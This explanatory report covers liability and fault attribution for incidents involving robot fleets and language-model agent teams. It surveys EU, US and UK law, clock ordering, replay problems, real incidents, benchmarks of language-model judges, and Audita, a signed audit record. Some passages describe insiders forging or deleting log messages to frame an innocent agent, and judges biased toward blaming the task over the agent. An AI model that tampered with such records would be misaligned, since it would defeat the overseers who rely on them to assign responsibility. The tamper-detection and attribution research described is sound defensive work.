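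The directive is about products, so it gives the worker little help if the fault was the manager's decision to let the carts learn without retesting the monitor. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly regulates how firms build and use AI systems, and doesn't settle who compensates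 an injured person.

### American and British rules

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Manufacturers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its own design. A claim about a learned policy is more likely to allege a design defect, and many states then require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Showing this usually requires an expert who understands the software. Courts may let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents don't normally happen without one, but this is harder to argue when several firms' machines were involved.

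American claimants have stronger means of getting evidence than European ones. They can demand documents and question engineers under oath before trial, and can also obtain records from companies they aren't suing, such as the warehouse operator. This helps them find an explanation, but they get less help than European claimants when nobody can find one. Juries also often divide responsibility by percentage, as one did between Tesla and a driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Because many states limit joint liability, an American worker could lose the share of compensation owed by a bankrupt supplier.

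Britain goes furthest in separating payment from explanation, but only for road vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, its insurer must pay the people injured, who don't have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. The rule applies even if the vehicle was only part of the cause, although a victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

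Someone must still establish that the vehicle was driving itself and that it caused the accident. A DSSAD's time-stamped entries would usually show whether the software was in control. Causation would be harder if a robotaxi stopped suddenly and two other cars collided behind it, but the injured people would at least be dealing with an insurer instead of three software firms. Extending the rule to warehouses would be fairly simple if operators had to insure whole sites. Extending it to public spaces shared by drones and robots from many owners would be harder, because the victim would first have to find out whose machine to claim against.

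### Records, silence and near misses

Presumptions may not lead firms to keep better records, although supporters expect them to because a firm without evidence can't rebut a presumption. The European rule on disclosure covers evidence that the defendant has. Under this rule, refusing to hand over logs triggers a presumption of defect, but never having kept them does not, unless the law required the firm to keep them. The claimant can still argue that the missing logs made proof excessively difficult, but would then need to show that a defect was likely.

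Suppose a maker expects ten claims of equal size, and courts presume a defect in half the cases without logs. If full logs would reveal a defect in three cases, the maker pays three claims with logs and five without, so keeping logs saves it money. If they would reveal a defect in eight, it pays eight claims with logs and five without, so keeping logs loses it money. The makers of the most dangerous products would gain most from keeping poor records. This incentive disappears only if courts presume a defect almost every time, or if the law requires the logs.

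Even a firm with good logs may prefer to stay silent. It can accept the presumption, pay one worker and keep its policy and learning data secret, but then other warehouses that use the same carts learn nothing about the hazard. Compensation may also leave the worker dissatisfied. In 2016 John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm that a robot caused but find no suitable person. A payment doesn't satisfy that wish, and people may keep looking for a scapegoat.

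Nobody can claim under the directive without damage, so a near miss like the one with the Austin school bus would produce no claim and no disclosure. Records of near misses may even count against the firm that keeps them. If ten earlier logs show carts nudging racks, the maker will find it difficult to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. A careful firm would use those logs to correct the carts, but a firm worried about liability might stop collecting them. The directive offers some reassurance to firms that make corrections, because a recall or an improved version does not by itself prove that the old version was defective.

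Consumer and industry groups disagree mainly about the presumptions. *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, from the European consumer organisation BEUC, welcomes the easier burden of proof, the inclusion of software, and the end of a rule that excluded property damage below €500. DIHK, the German chambers of commerce, objected that the German bill's rules on proof went further than the directive required and would create disproportionate paperwork. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, written for companies that may be sued, warns that terms such as "obvious malfunction" are undefined and that Sweden thinks the presumptions reverse the burden of proof in practice. It adds that insurers already factor the new risks into their premiums and conditions.

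Industry also fears many more lawsuits. In its slides, BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, predicts a significant rise in mass claims, helped by new collective procedures and outside investors who finance litigation. At present, the complaint about vague terms has more support than this forecast, because the drafts already differ while no court has applied the new rules. Member states must publish their higher courts' final judgments, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. The Commission must also report on the directive's costs and benefits and on the availability of insurance by 9 December 2030.

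## Can the records of many robots be joined into one account?

The three firms have to agree on what happened, and in what order, before they can divide the bill for the fallen rack. A group of robots doesn't produce a common timeline by itself, because each machine stamps its entries with its own clock. Yet supporters of recorders, self-explaining systems and computed causes all assume a shared order of events. Cart B's explanation may refer to what cart A was doing at the time, and a structural causal model has a single state of the world at each step.

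The views differ on how much gaps in the joint timeline matter. For those who want to calculate causes, a gap is missing evidence, so better clocks and shared formats are worth paying for. Those who investigate the organisation, or who want to pay victims promptly, can often manage with a rough order of events.

### Clocks that disagree

Suppose each cart's clock may be wrong by up to 40 milliseconds in either direction. Cart A's log puts its push at 7.250 seconds past the minute, and cart B's log puts its push at 7.310. Cart A therefore pushed between 7.210 and 7.290, and cart B between 7.270 and 7.350. These ranges overlap, so cart B may have pushed first. Timestamps alone can't establish the order of two events on different carts if the logged times are less than 80 milliseconds apart. A cart moving at 2 metres a second covers 16 centimetres in that time, which may determine whether it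 hits the rack or stops short of it.

The order of events can change a finding about cause. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, cart A's push is a cause by itself only if it toppled the rack before cart B arrived.

Clocks also drift. An ordinary quartz clock might gain or lose 20 microseconds every second, or about 1.7 seconds a day, so it would be 40 milliseconds out after 33 minutes. Robots therefore correct their clocks over the network. A cart sends a request at time t₁ by its own clock. A time server receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ by the server's clock, and the cart receives the reply at t₄ by its own. The cart estimates how far its clock is behind as

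offset = ½[(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)]

If the four times are 100, 160, 162 and 142 milliseconds, the offset is ½(60 + 20) = 40 milliseconds. This assumes both messages took equally long. They spent 40 milliseconds travelling in total, so the true offset could be anywhere from 20 to 60 milliseconds, depending on how that time was split between them. On a busy warehouse Wi-Fi network, delays are longer and less even, so the error grows. Suitable wired networks can keep clocks within a microsecond of each other, and machines outdoors can take the time from navigation satellites.

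A fleet should log every clock correction with its possible error. Otherwise, if a clock jumps back 50 milliseconds during an incident, even one cart's entries may appear in the wrong order. Investigators can sometimes also align clocks afterwards. When two carts collide, both motion sensors register the same jolt, and the difference between the timestamps shows how far apart the clocks were at that moment.

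### Ordering events without clocks

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order some events without trusting any clock. Under Lamport's definition, event x *happened before* event y if one of these holds:

- the same agent did both, and x came first
- x is the sending of a message and y is its receipt
- a chain of such steps leads from x to y

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither "happened before" the other, meaning that no recorded chain of messages could have carried an effect from one to the other. Concurrent events may have occurred at different times.

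Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the 1980s, let a program work out this relation. Each agent keeps a row of counters, one for every agent in the system. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole row to any message it sends. The receiver compares that row with its own, keeps the larger value for each agent, and then adds one to its own counter.

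Suppose the warehouse planner sends cart A a route, cart A accepts it, and the planner sends the monitor an updated list of routes. Cart A then enters the aisle.

| Event | Planner | Cart A | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sends the route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart A receives the route | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cart A sends its acceptance | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Planner receives the acceptance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Planner sends the new list | 3 | 2 | 0 |
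| Monitor receives the new list | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cart A enters the aisle | 1 | 3 | 0 |

One event happened before another if none of its counters is larger than the other event's matching counter and at least one is smaller. Cart A's acceptance (1, 2, 0) therefore came before the monitor received the list (3, 2, 1), even if the timestamps suggest the reverse. Cart A's entry into the aisle (1, 3, 0) has a lower planner counter than the monitor's receipt of the list but a higher cart A counter, so the two are concurrent. An investigator can't tell from the messages whether the monitor had the new list when the cart entered, but could tell from the timestamps if they were more than 80 milliseconds apart.

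A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 1,000 counters. At 4 bytes each, they would add 4 kilobytes to every message, which may be much longer than the message itself. Messages can be shorter if each carries a unique number that both sender and receiver log, because investigators can then calculate the counters afterwards. But all three firms' products must preserve the numbers. If the planner's software discards them, the link between records is lost at that point.

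Even a complete chain shows only that one event could have influenced another. Cart A might have ignored the planner's route, so investigators would still need a counterfactual test to find out whether the message mattered.

### Influence without a message

Robots also affect one another through the space they share. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) includes a video of three Waymos blocking a residential street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third seemed to have stopped when it sensed them. If the cars exchanged no messages, a vector clock would label the crash and the third car's stop as concurrent, even though the crash apparently led to the stop.

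Investigators can fill some of these gaps by treating a sighting like a message. If the third car logged an object exactly where the first car logged its own position, investigators can link the first car's position to the third car's decision.

A blocked view is harder to find because it leaves no entry in the log. Suppose cart A is one metre wide and stands two metres in front of cart B's camera. Six metres from the camera, it hides a strip three metres wide. A worker standing there will not appear in cart B's log, and may not appear in cart A's if its sensors face the other way. By itself, cart B's log looks like the log of a cart in an empty aisle. Investigators must combine both carts' positions with the shape of cart A to work out that cart B's camera could not have detected a worker there. They also need a witness or a ceiling camera to know that the worker was there.

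### Why a replay may come out differently

Once the logs are in order, investigators may want to replay the recorded situation by running it through the same software. The result can differ from the original even if they have the right version of every policy.

One reason is that several parts of the robot's software run at once, and their order depends on how busy the processor is. Suppose cart B plans its movement every 100 milliseconds. If its camera program reports the rack one millisecond after a planning step instead of one millisecond before, the cart travels another 20 centimetres before it reacts.

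Messages can also go missing. In ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, developers can send sensor data on a "best effort" basis, without resending lost messages. The recording program receives its own copies, so it may save an image that the cart's controller never got, or lose one that the controller used. Replaying the recording then gives the controller different information from what it had in the warehouse.

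A subtler problem is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which action a policy chooses when it scores "push" and "stop" almost equally.

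One of engineers' two main remedies is to record the order in which things happened inside the robot. Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) built ros2_tracing, a tool that logs when each part of a ROS 2 program sends a message and when another part starts to handle it. With all of its logging points switched on, it delayed each message by an average of 0.0033 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the typical delay from Paltrinieri and Ferrando's command monitor. The added delay is therefore a poor reason not to record the order. However, the trace doesn't hold the images, and someone must still build a replay program that follows the recorded order.

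Developers can also write software that always runs in the same order. Lingua Franca, a programming language from a group that includes researchers at Berkeley, gives each message a logical time, and programs handle messages in that order even if they arrive in a different one. To keep this order across several robots without a central coordinator, a program has to wait in case a message with an earlier time is still on its way. If messages can take 10 milliseconds to arrive and two clocks can differ by 80 milliseconds, the program must wait 90 milliseconds, during which a cart moving at 2 metres a second travels 18 centimetres. Poorly synchronised clocks therefore slow this kind of software down, as well as making logs harder to read.

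Without either remedy, investigators can run the replay many times. If cart B pushes the rack in 97 of 100 runs, small timing differences probably don't explain the push. If it pushes the rack in only three, investigators need to find out what was unusual about the real run.

Replaying a whole fleet is much harder than replaying one cart. The recorded images match only the movements that took place, so if investigators make cart A stop in the replay, cart B's recorded view of cart A is wrong from then on. They need a simulator to create the new view, and cart B's response to it will change what cart A sees. Errors in the simulator can grow each time one cart responds to the other.

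### The Erith fire and the Orlando drones

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and caused a fire. About 800 staff evacuated, and firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Ocado had to cancel customers' orders (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1% of the grid on which the robots run, but did not explain why the robots collided.

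One robot's log might have shown a slipping wheel or a late response to a stop command. Investigators would have needed to combine the three robots' logs with the control software's to learn whether two robots had orders to enter the same square, or whether the third ran into two that had already stopped. The 2019 fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse was simpler in this respect, because investigators traced it to one charging unit and one robot.

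In the Lake Eola accident, each drone's memory card held data on only that drone, and other facts came from observing the swarm as a whole. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the layers of drones lifted off unevenly, then shifted position and height as they moved into their first picture, and collided. Video of the show confirmed this.

The operator discovered the seven-degree misalignment by reviewing the aircraft logs. A rotation of that size shifts a drone by about 6 metres if it is 50 metres from the show's centre, but by only 60 centimetres if it is 5 metres from the centre. Someone who had only the log from the closer drone could easily mistake the shift for ordinary positioning error.

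Five drones probably fell into the lake, and nobody recovered them. If one of those was the first to collide, its neighbours' cards would be the best evidence of what it did. The failure to send the flight-path file, by contrast, happened on the ground. If dozens of cards were missing the same data, investigators would have good reason to stop looking for faults in individual drones and examine what the crew had sent.

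### San Francisco loses power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

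One car's log could show that it reached a dark traffic signal, asked for confirmation and waited. Waymo designed its cars to do this, so an engineer might find nothing wrong with the car. The backlog arose because many cars asked at once. If the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 50, then after 55 minutes 550 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait nearly 14 minutes. The cars have delayed one another without exchanging a message, and only the assistants' queue would show how this happened.

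Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. It added that this may be difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

On 30 January, Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the state's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city answered in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), using its own emergency and transport records. Together the two filings make one timeline.

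| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First signal failures detected | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic | City |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own sites have lost power | Waymo |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation start to far exceed the usual number | Waymo |
| 17:14 | Dispatch of an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo then blocks | City |
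| 17:28 | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about that car | City |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking the way to a fire | City |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the second car | City |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports than at any other time that day | City |

The combined timeline shows that the Waymo at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, which neither side emphasised. The surge therefore can't explain that case. Perhaps the car couldn't handle the fire scene itself. The backlog is a better fit for the case of the ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, but confirming this would require the log of the car involved and the time at which an assistant answered its request.

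The two sides' totals are harder to combine. Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFMTA found 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city's figure includes only incidents that somebody reported with a location, and transport controllers described more incidents aloud than anyone wrote down. Waymo's count of stops includes ordinary traffic delays. By the commission's definition, a stop counts only if the car could not have proceeded without outside help, but Waymo notes that nobody can be sure of this in every case unless an expert reviews each stop.

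SFCTA, the county transportation authority, probably counted stops as cars when it described "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled, almost twice the number Waymo had in the area. The accounts also differ on how many cars emergency crews moved themselves. Waymo knew of two cases, and the city had documented at least four.

To resolve such differences, investigators would have to match each of the city's incidents to a particular car. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). When the city replied in February, it still had no access to the location or length of individual stops. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how many remote assistants it had for each car, which investigators would need to know to reconstruct the queue.

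Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Wang reports that it can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to ask. This should shorten the queue, but after the next power cut, investigators will also need a record of when each car received the notice.

### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and knew of no injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They suspected a "system failure", and Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation.

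A single car's log might show a lost connection or a command to stop, but investigators would need the whole fleet's logs to see the pattern of stops. If all the cars stopped within the same second, investigators would suspect a shared command or server. If the stops spread over several minutes, each car may have timed out waiting for a response, or some may have been stuck behind others. Investigators can't use police reports to distinguish these possibilities because people call some time after a car has stopped.

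Investigators in Orlando and San Francisco needed records from the ground crew, the remote assistants and the city more than they needed better clocks. The published explanations don't depend on differences of a few milliseconds. This supports the view that a rough order of events is enough, at least for deciding what to change. But fine timing could matter a great deal at Erith, or in a dispute between two cart makers about whose cart pushed first.

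### Shared formats

Records from different companies are easier to join if they use the same units, times and names. Kacianka and colleagues therefore recommend standardised logs, with a common date format and list of event types. They also want engineers to be able to add new kinds of entry, because nobody can list every relevant event when designing a machine.

ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, proposes such a format for road vehicles. All vehicles use the same time scale and global coordinates. Each vehicle reports its own speed, heading and size, and the position of each object it has perceived. Investigators could use this data to check whether one car had seen another, and so find some of the influences that don't appear in messages.

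Joining logs that use different time scales can introduce large errors. The proposed format counts milliseconds from the start of 2004 and ignores leap seconds, the occasional corrections to civil time. By 2022, it was five seconds ahead of civil time. If an investigator joined a log in this format to one in civil time without correcting for the difference, a car travelling at 50 km/h would appear 69 metres from its true position. That error is far larger than the clock errors in the warehouse example.

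The format attaches a confidence value to each object's coordinates but not to the timestamp, so investigators would have to find the clock error elsewhere. It is also not binding, and it covers what a driving system perceived and did but not how it chose its actions. An end-to-end network that produces no list of objects would leave much of the format empty. Warehouses have a partial equivalent in VDA 5050, a German industry standard through which carts from different makers exchange orders and status messages with a central controller. It is designed to run the fleet, so it doesn't require carts to save the sensor data behind a decision.

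The robots' records will lack any event that no machine detected, whatever format they use. Kacianka and colleagues suggest adding outside observers, such as surveillance cameras, which often capture things the designers did not think to log. In the warehouse, a camera above the aisle could show both carts, the rack and the worker, with timestamps from a single clock, but not what either cart had sensed or how hard each was pushing.

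## Can a finding of responsibility withstand disputed evidence?

Even if the three firms agreed on one timeline, they could dispute the evidence behind it. The cart maker might allege that somebody edited the monitor's log after the accident. Even if the log is shown to be unaltered, a firm can dispute the method used to reach a finding from it, or deny that it had any duty to act differently. Du and Chen point out that engineers usually build logs for debugging. Such logs don't prove who wrote an entry, what order the entries were made in, or whether any are missing.

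An operator who only wants to know what to repair can accept some doubt, because a needless repair does less harm than a wrong accusation. Calculating degrees of responsibility requires firmer evidence, because even a precise number is useless if it comes from a forged log.

### Language models as judges of fault

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask which agent was at fault. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, which exchange messages and use tools to complete a task. Each run has labels for the agent at fault and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

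*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. Another made the decisive error at step 16, when it overlooked a film in that table, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six.

The best methods in the original tests named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Later methods do better, partly by directing the language model to the steps that matter. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures that its developers created by planting errors and replaying runs with changed steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, a filter that learns what successful runs look like and passes the most unusual fifth of the steps, with their immediate context, to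 a language-model judge. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects.

| Method, tested on Who&When | Right agent | Right step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods in the original tests | 53.5% | 14.2% | Du and Chen |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 44.6% | 16.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
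| Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly | 50.5% | 32.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| AgenTracer | 63.6% | 32.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DuoTrace with a judge called CORRECT | 72.3% | 50.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |

The best of these still misses the decisive step in almost half the runs. A newer model alone doesn't solve the problem. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, which found the step in at most 32% of the runs by automatically built teams and 19% of those by hand-built teams.

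Scores also depend heavily on the test. *Who&When Pro* is a larger benchmark of 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. ReCast, which examines a language model's internal activity instead of its answers, found the right step in 91.4% of the Pro cases after training on others from the same benchmark, but in only 41.6% of cases on the original Who&When. The Pro cases Jin and colleagues used were easier, since a random guess found the right step 26% of the time, compared with 16% and 6% on the two parts of the original.

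Results can differ widely even on the same benchmark. When Deng and colleagues gave language models whole logs from 300 Pro cases, the models found the step in 68% to 72% of them. In a similar test on 1,251 cases, Jin and colleagues got 21% to 33%. The two groups used different models and selections of cases. A firm held responsible on the basis of a language model's output could easily find a published error rate that suited its defence.

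A judge can also identify the right agent but misidentify its mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one model, judging the hand-built teams' runs, named the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9% of the time. That would be a serious weakness in a dispute, because the monitor's supplier can't answer an accusation that doesn't identify the mistake.

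Fault is even harder to assign when several agents share it. *AgentSoV* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on cases where more than one agent might be at fault. The model ranked a faulty agent first 84.2% of the time but named exactly the right set only 16.5% of the time. The paper's method, which models how errors spread between agents, raises the second figure to 46.8%. In the warehouse, a judge could correctly name cart A and still leave out cart B and the monitor.

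In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue against judging from finished logs at all, because reading a log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. In a safety benchmark they analyzed, responses from online services delivered the harmful instruction in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the tasks, so the first figure is little evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses.

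One proposed remedy is to change the suspected step and run the system again. Some automated judges can already do part of this. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes one that investigates failed software tasks by running code and tests. With the best model, its agreement with human annotators was 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.929. Weaker models tended to blame the task for being defective when the agent was at fault, a bias that would favor the agent's maker.

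### A record that exposes tampering

Du and Chen's system, Audita, requires each message an agent sends to include its content, the earlier messages the agent is acting on, and the intended effect. When the planner reroutes cart A, for instance, its message might cite a congestion report and give "cart A is in aisle 4" as the intended effect. The sender adds a digital signature made with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The recipient signs a receipt, which remains as evidence if the message later disappears.

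At the end of each fixed period, a recorder seals the messages. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each one. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the Merkle root. Changing a single word in any message would change the root, so nobody can alter the messages unnoticed once the firms, the insurer and the regulator all hold copies of the root. The recorder also chains each root to the one before, which fixes the order of the periods.

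A firm can prove that one message belongs to a record without showing the whole record. For a period with 1,024 messages, it needs only that message and ten other hashes, because 1,024 halves to 1 in ten steps. The records also take little storage. A signed message takes 393 bytes, and the record of a complete simulated incident takes 118 kilobytes.

The signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. If cart A signs a wrong position, the record preserves the wrong position. Somebody could also delete a message before its period is sealed. Du and Chen do not guarantee against such deletion and rely instead on short periods and several copies of the recorder.

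The citations are a weaker point. Du and Chen treat a citation as the sender's admission that it acted because of the earlier message. But the driving models that write out their reasons show that a stated reason may have little to do with the action. An agent might cite a message that didn't affect its action, or omit one that did. Replay can expose the first mistake, but the second is a bigger problem because Audita uses the citations to decide which messages to examine.

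### From messages to a verdict

Investigators first state the outcome as a condition that a program can check. In the simulated facility, this condition was usually that a person came within half a metre of a robot. Audita follows the citations back from the movements that produced the outcome and collects the messages that led to them. It also adds any required message that nobody sent, such as a halt.

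Audita then checks whether each command took effect and contributed to the outcome. Suppose two programs both order a robot to speed up, but the second order never takes effect because somebody has locked out the controls it uses. The messages would be the same if both orders had worked, and only the recorded movements would differ. Audita drops the second order before calculating any counterfactual.

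Audita finds the actual causes among the remaining messages and omissions, using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and gives each agent a degree of responsibility. It then removes each proposed cause, reruns the incident, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin. Because of this test, Audita should miss real causes more often than it reports false ones.

Audita's verdict for each agent lists the four elements of negligence separately: the duties that applied, whether the agent breached any of them, its degree of responsibility, and the harm. Audita also marks agents that only passed on what they received.

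Audita defines an agent as culpable if it breached a duty and its degree is above zero. The formal definition doesn't require the breach to be the act that caused the harm. A cart that failed to send an unrelated status report, then pushed the rack while obeying every rule about pushing, could count as culpable for the injury. A court applying negligence law would ask whether the breach itself led to the harm, and a defence lawyer would probably raise this early.

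### What the theorems promise

The strongest guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Engineers can rerun the whole system exactly, with the same models, software versions and random numbers.
- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

Otherwise, the attacker may control some of the agents and the network, and may sign malicious messages with its own keys.

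The first theorem shows that Audita will never find an agent culpable if the agent kept to its registered duties, whatever other agents do or write about it. This is because Audita judges a breach only from the agent's own messages and omissions and the information the agent had. An innocent agent can still be a cause, since dishonest insiders can arrange their own behaviour so that its ordinary action becomes decisive. Audita will then correctly report that the innocent agent was involved.

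The second theorem deals with such insiders. If investigators have a declared standard for how each agent should have behaved, they can identify the departures from it that made the innocent agent decisive, and anyone can check the result by replay. The fifth theorem extends the protection to this procedure, so that nobody can use it to convict an agent whose departure broke no duty.

The third theorem is about destroyed evidence. Audita reports each agent's degree of responsibility as a range that covers every possibility for the missing messages. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm and somebody deletes one from the sealed record, the other agent's degree changes from ½ to a range of ½ to 1. The deletion widens the range but doesn't raise its lower end. The report also lists the missing message and its author, so a guilty firm can't clear itself by deleting a message unnoticed.

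The fourth theorem shows that no standard of breach based on the record alone can both clear every agent that did its duty and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm, because an agent can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake. If a cart processed its images correctly and still took the rack for a pallet, an auditor would need evidence from outside the record to know that the object was a rack.

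### Tests on arithmetic and simulated robots

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided each problem, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults and measured each method's error by adding up the differences between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the true ones. If two agents each have a true degree of ½ and a method reports 0 for both, its error is ½ + ½ = 1.

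| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita's error is about a quarter of the judge's, but the comparison is biased in Audita's favour because the "true" degrees of responsibility came from the same combination of causation and duty that Audita calculates. By that definition, a solver and the aggregator shared the fault in 138 of 145 failures, whereas the judge could name only one culprit. When duties were left out of its calculation, Audita did no better than changing one message at a time. The results therefore show that Audita applies its own definition of fault well, but not that a court or an engineer should adopt that definition.

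The size of the advantage also depends on the language model. With the weakest of the three, Shapley shares had the lower error, 0.041 against 0.111.

The robot tests used CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility where several robots work near people. Audita recovered the planted degrees of responsibility exactly in every type of incident. A separately written program supplied the right answers, so the match is good evidence against programming errors, but that program used the same definitions as Audita. Du and Chen based most of the incident types on their collection of real accident records. They have not tested Audita on physical robots or a working fleet.

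The most worrying result for language-model judges is that they named someone in all 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita named no one, but its task was easier because no agent's message led to the harm and it had nothing to grade. The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, which is much older than the models in the latest Who&When tests, so newer judges might answer "NONE" more often. Until someone tests this, investigators should not treat a language model's answer to "who did this?" as evidence that any agent caused the accident.

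In another 74 incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent the halt required before the worker went in. Every command that was sent followed the rules, but changing one message at a time always wrongly implicated the robot's commander. The language models blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers explicitly listed the silent supervisor as a possible culprit. Audita blamed only the omission. Missing safeguards are common in the real accident records, so these incidents may be a more useful test than the accidents with no culprit.

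Du and Chen also tampered with the evidence. On a copy of the record without signatures, forged messages led to a finding against an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. On the signed record, the forged messages changed nothing. Deleting messages widened the ranges, but the true degree always stayed inside them. In 600 further incidents, insiders with valid keys made an innocent agent a genuine cause every time, yet Audita never found it culpable. Du and Chen based these attacks on the theorems, so the results show whether the program has the properties proved for it. An attacker outside the three assumptions might do better.

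Audita loses its advantage when nobody can rerun the system. Who&When contains only finished logs, so Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita that only reads logs. It named the right agent in 40.8% of runs, while judges using the same language model did so in 41.3% to 51.1%. It found the right step in 32.1% of runs, within the judges' range of 25.5% to 33.7%.

### Unrecorded influence and inexact reruns

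In a fleet, the second assumption is the hardest to meet, because robots constantly influence one another by moving. Du and Chen tested this by leaving 31% of the agents' coordination unrecorded. Audita then missed 15.7% of the responsibility, but in 1,200 simulated incidents it never assigned too much to anyone. The share missed in a real warehouse could be larger or smaller, depending on what goes unrecorded. If Audita finds that an agent was not involved, this therefore means only that the recorded messages don't implicate it.

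The first assumption can fail in ways that are hard to detect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed program. Five restored copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

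The researchers had set the same random seed each time, but the saved state didn't record how far the original run had advanced through the random number sequence. Once they restored that position, every difference disappeared. An investigator who compares reruns only with one another could therefore be consistently wrong, so the check has to include the original run. Comparing only the final results would also have missed the differences, because the results matched in all 24 cases even when the steps differed.

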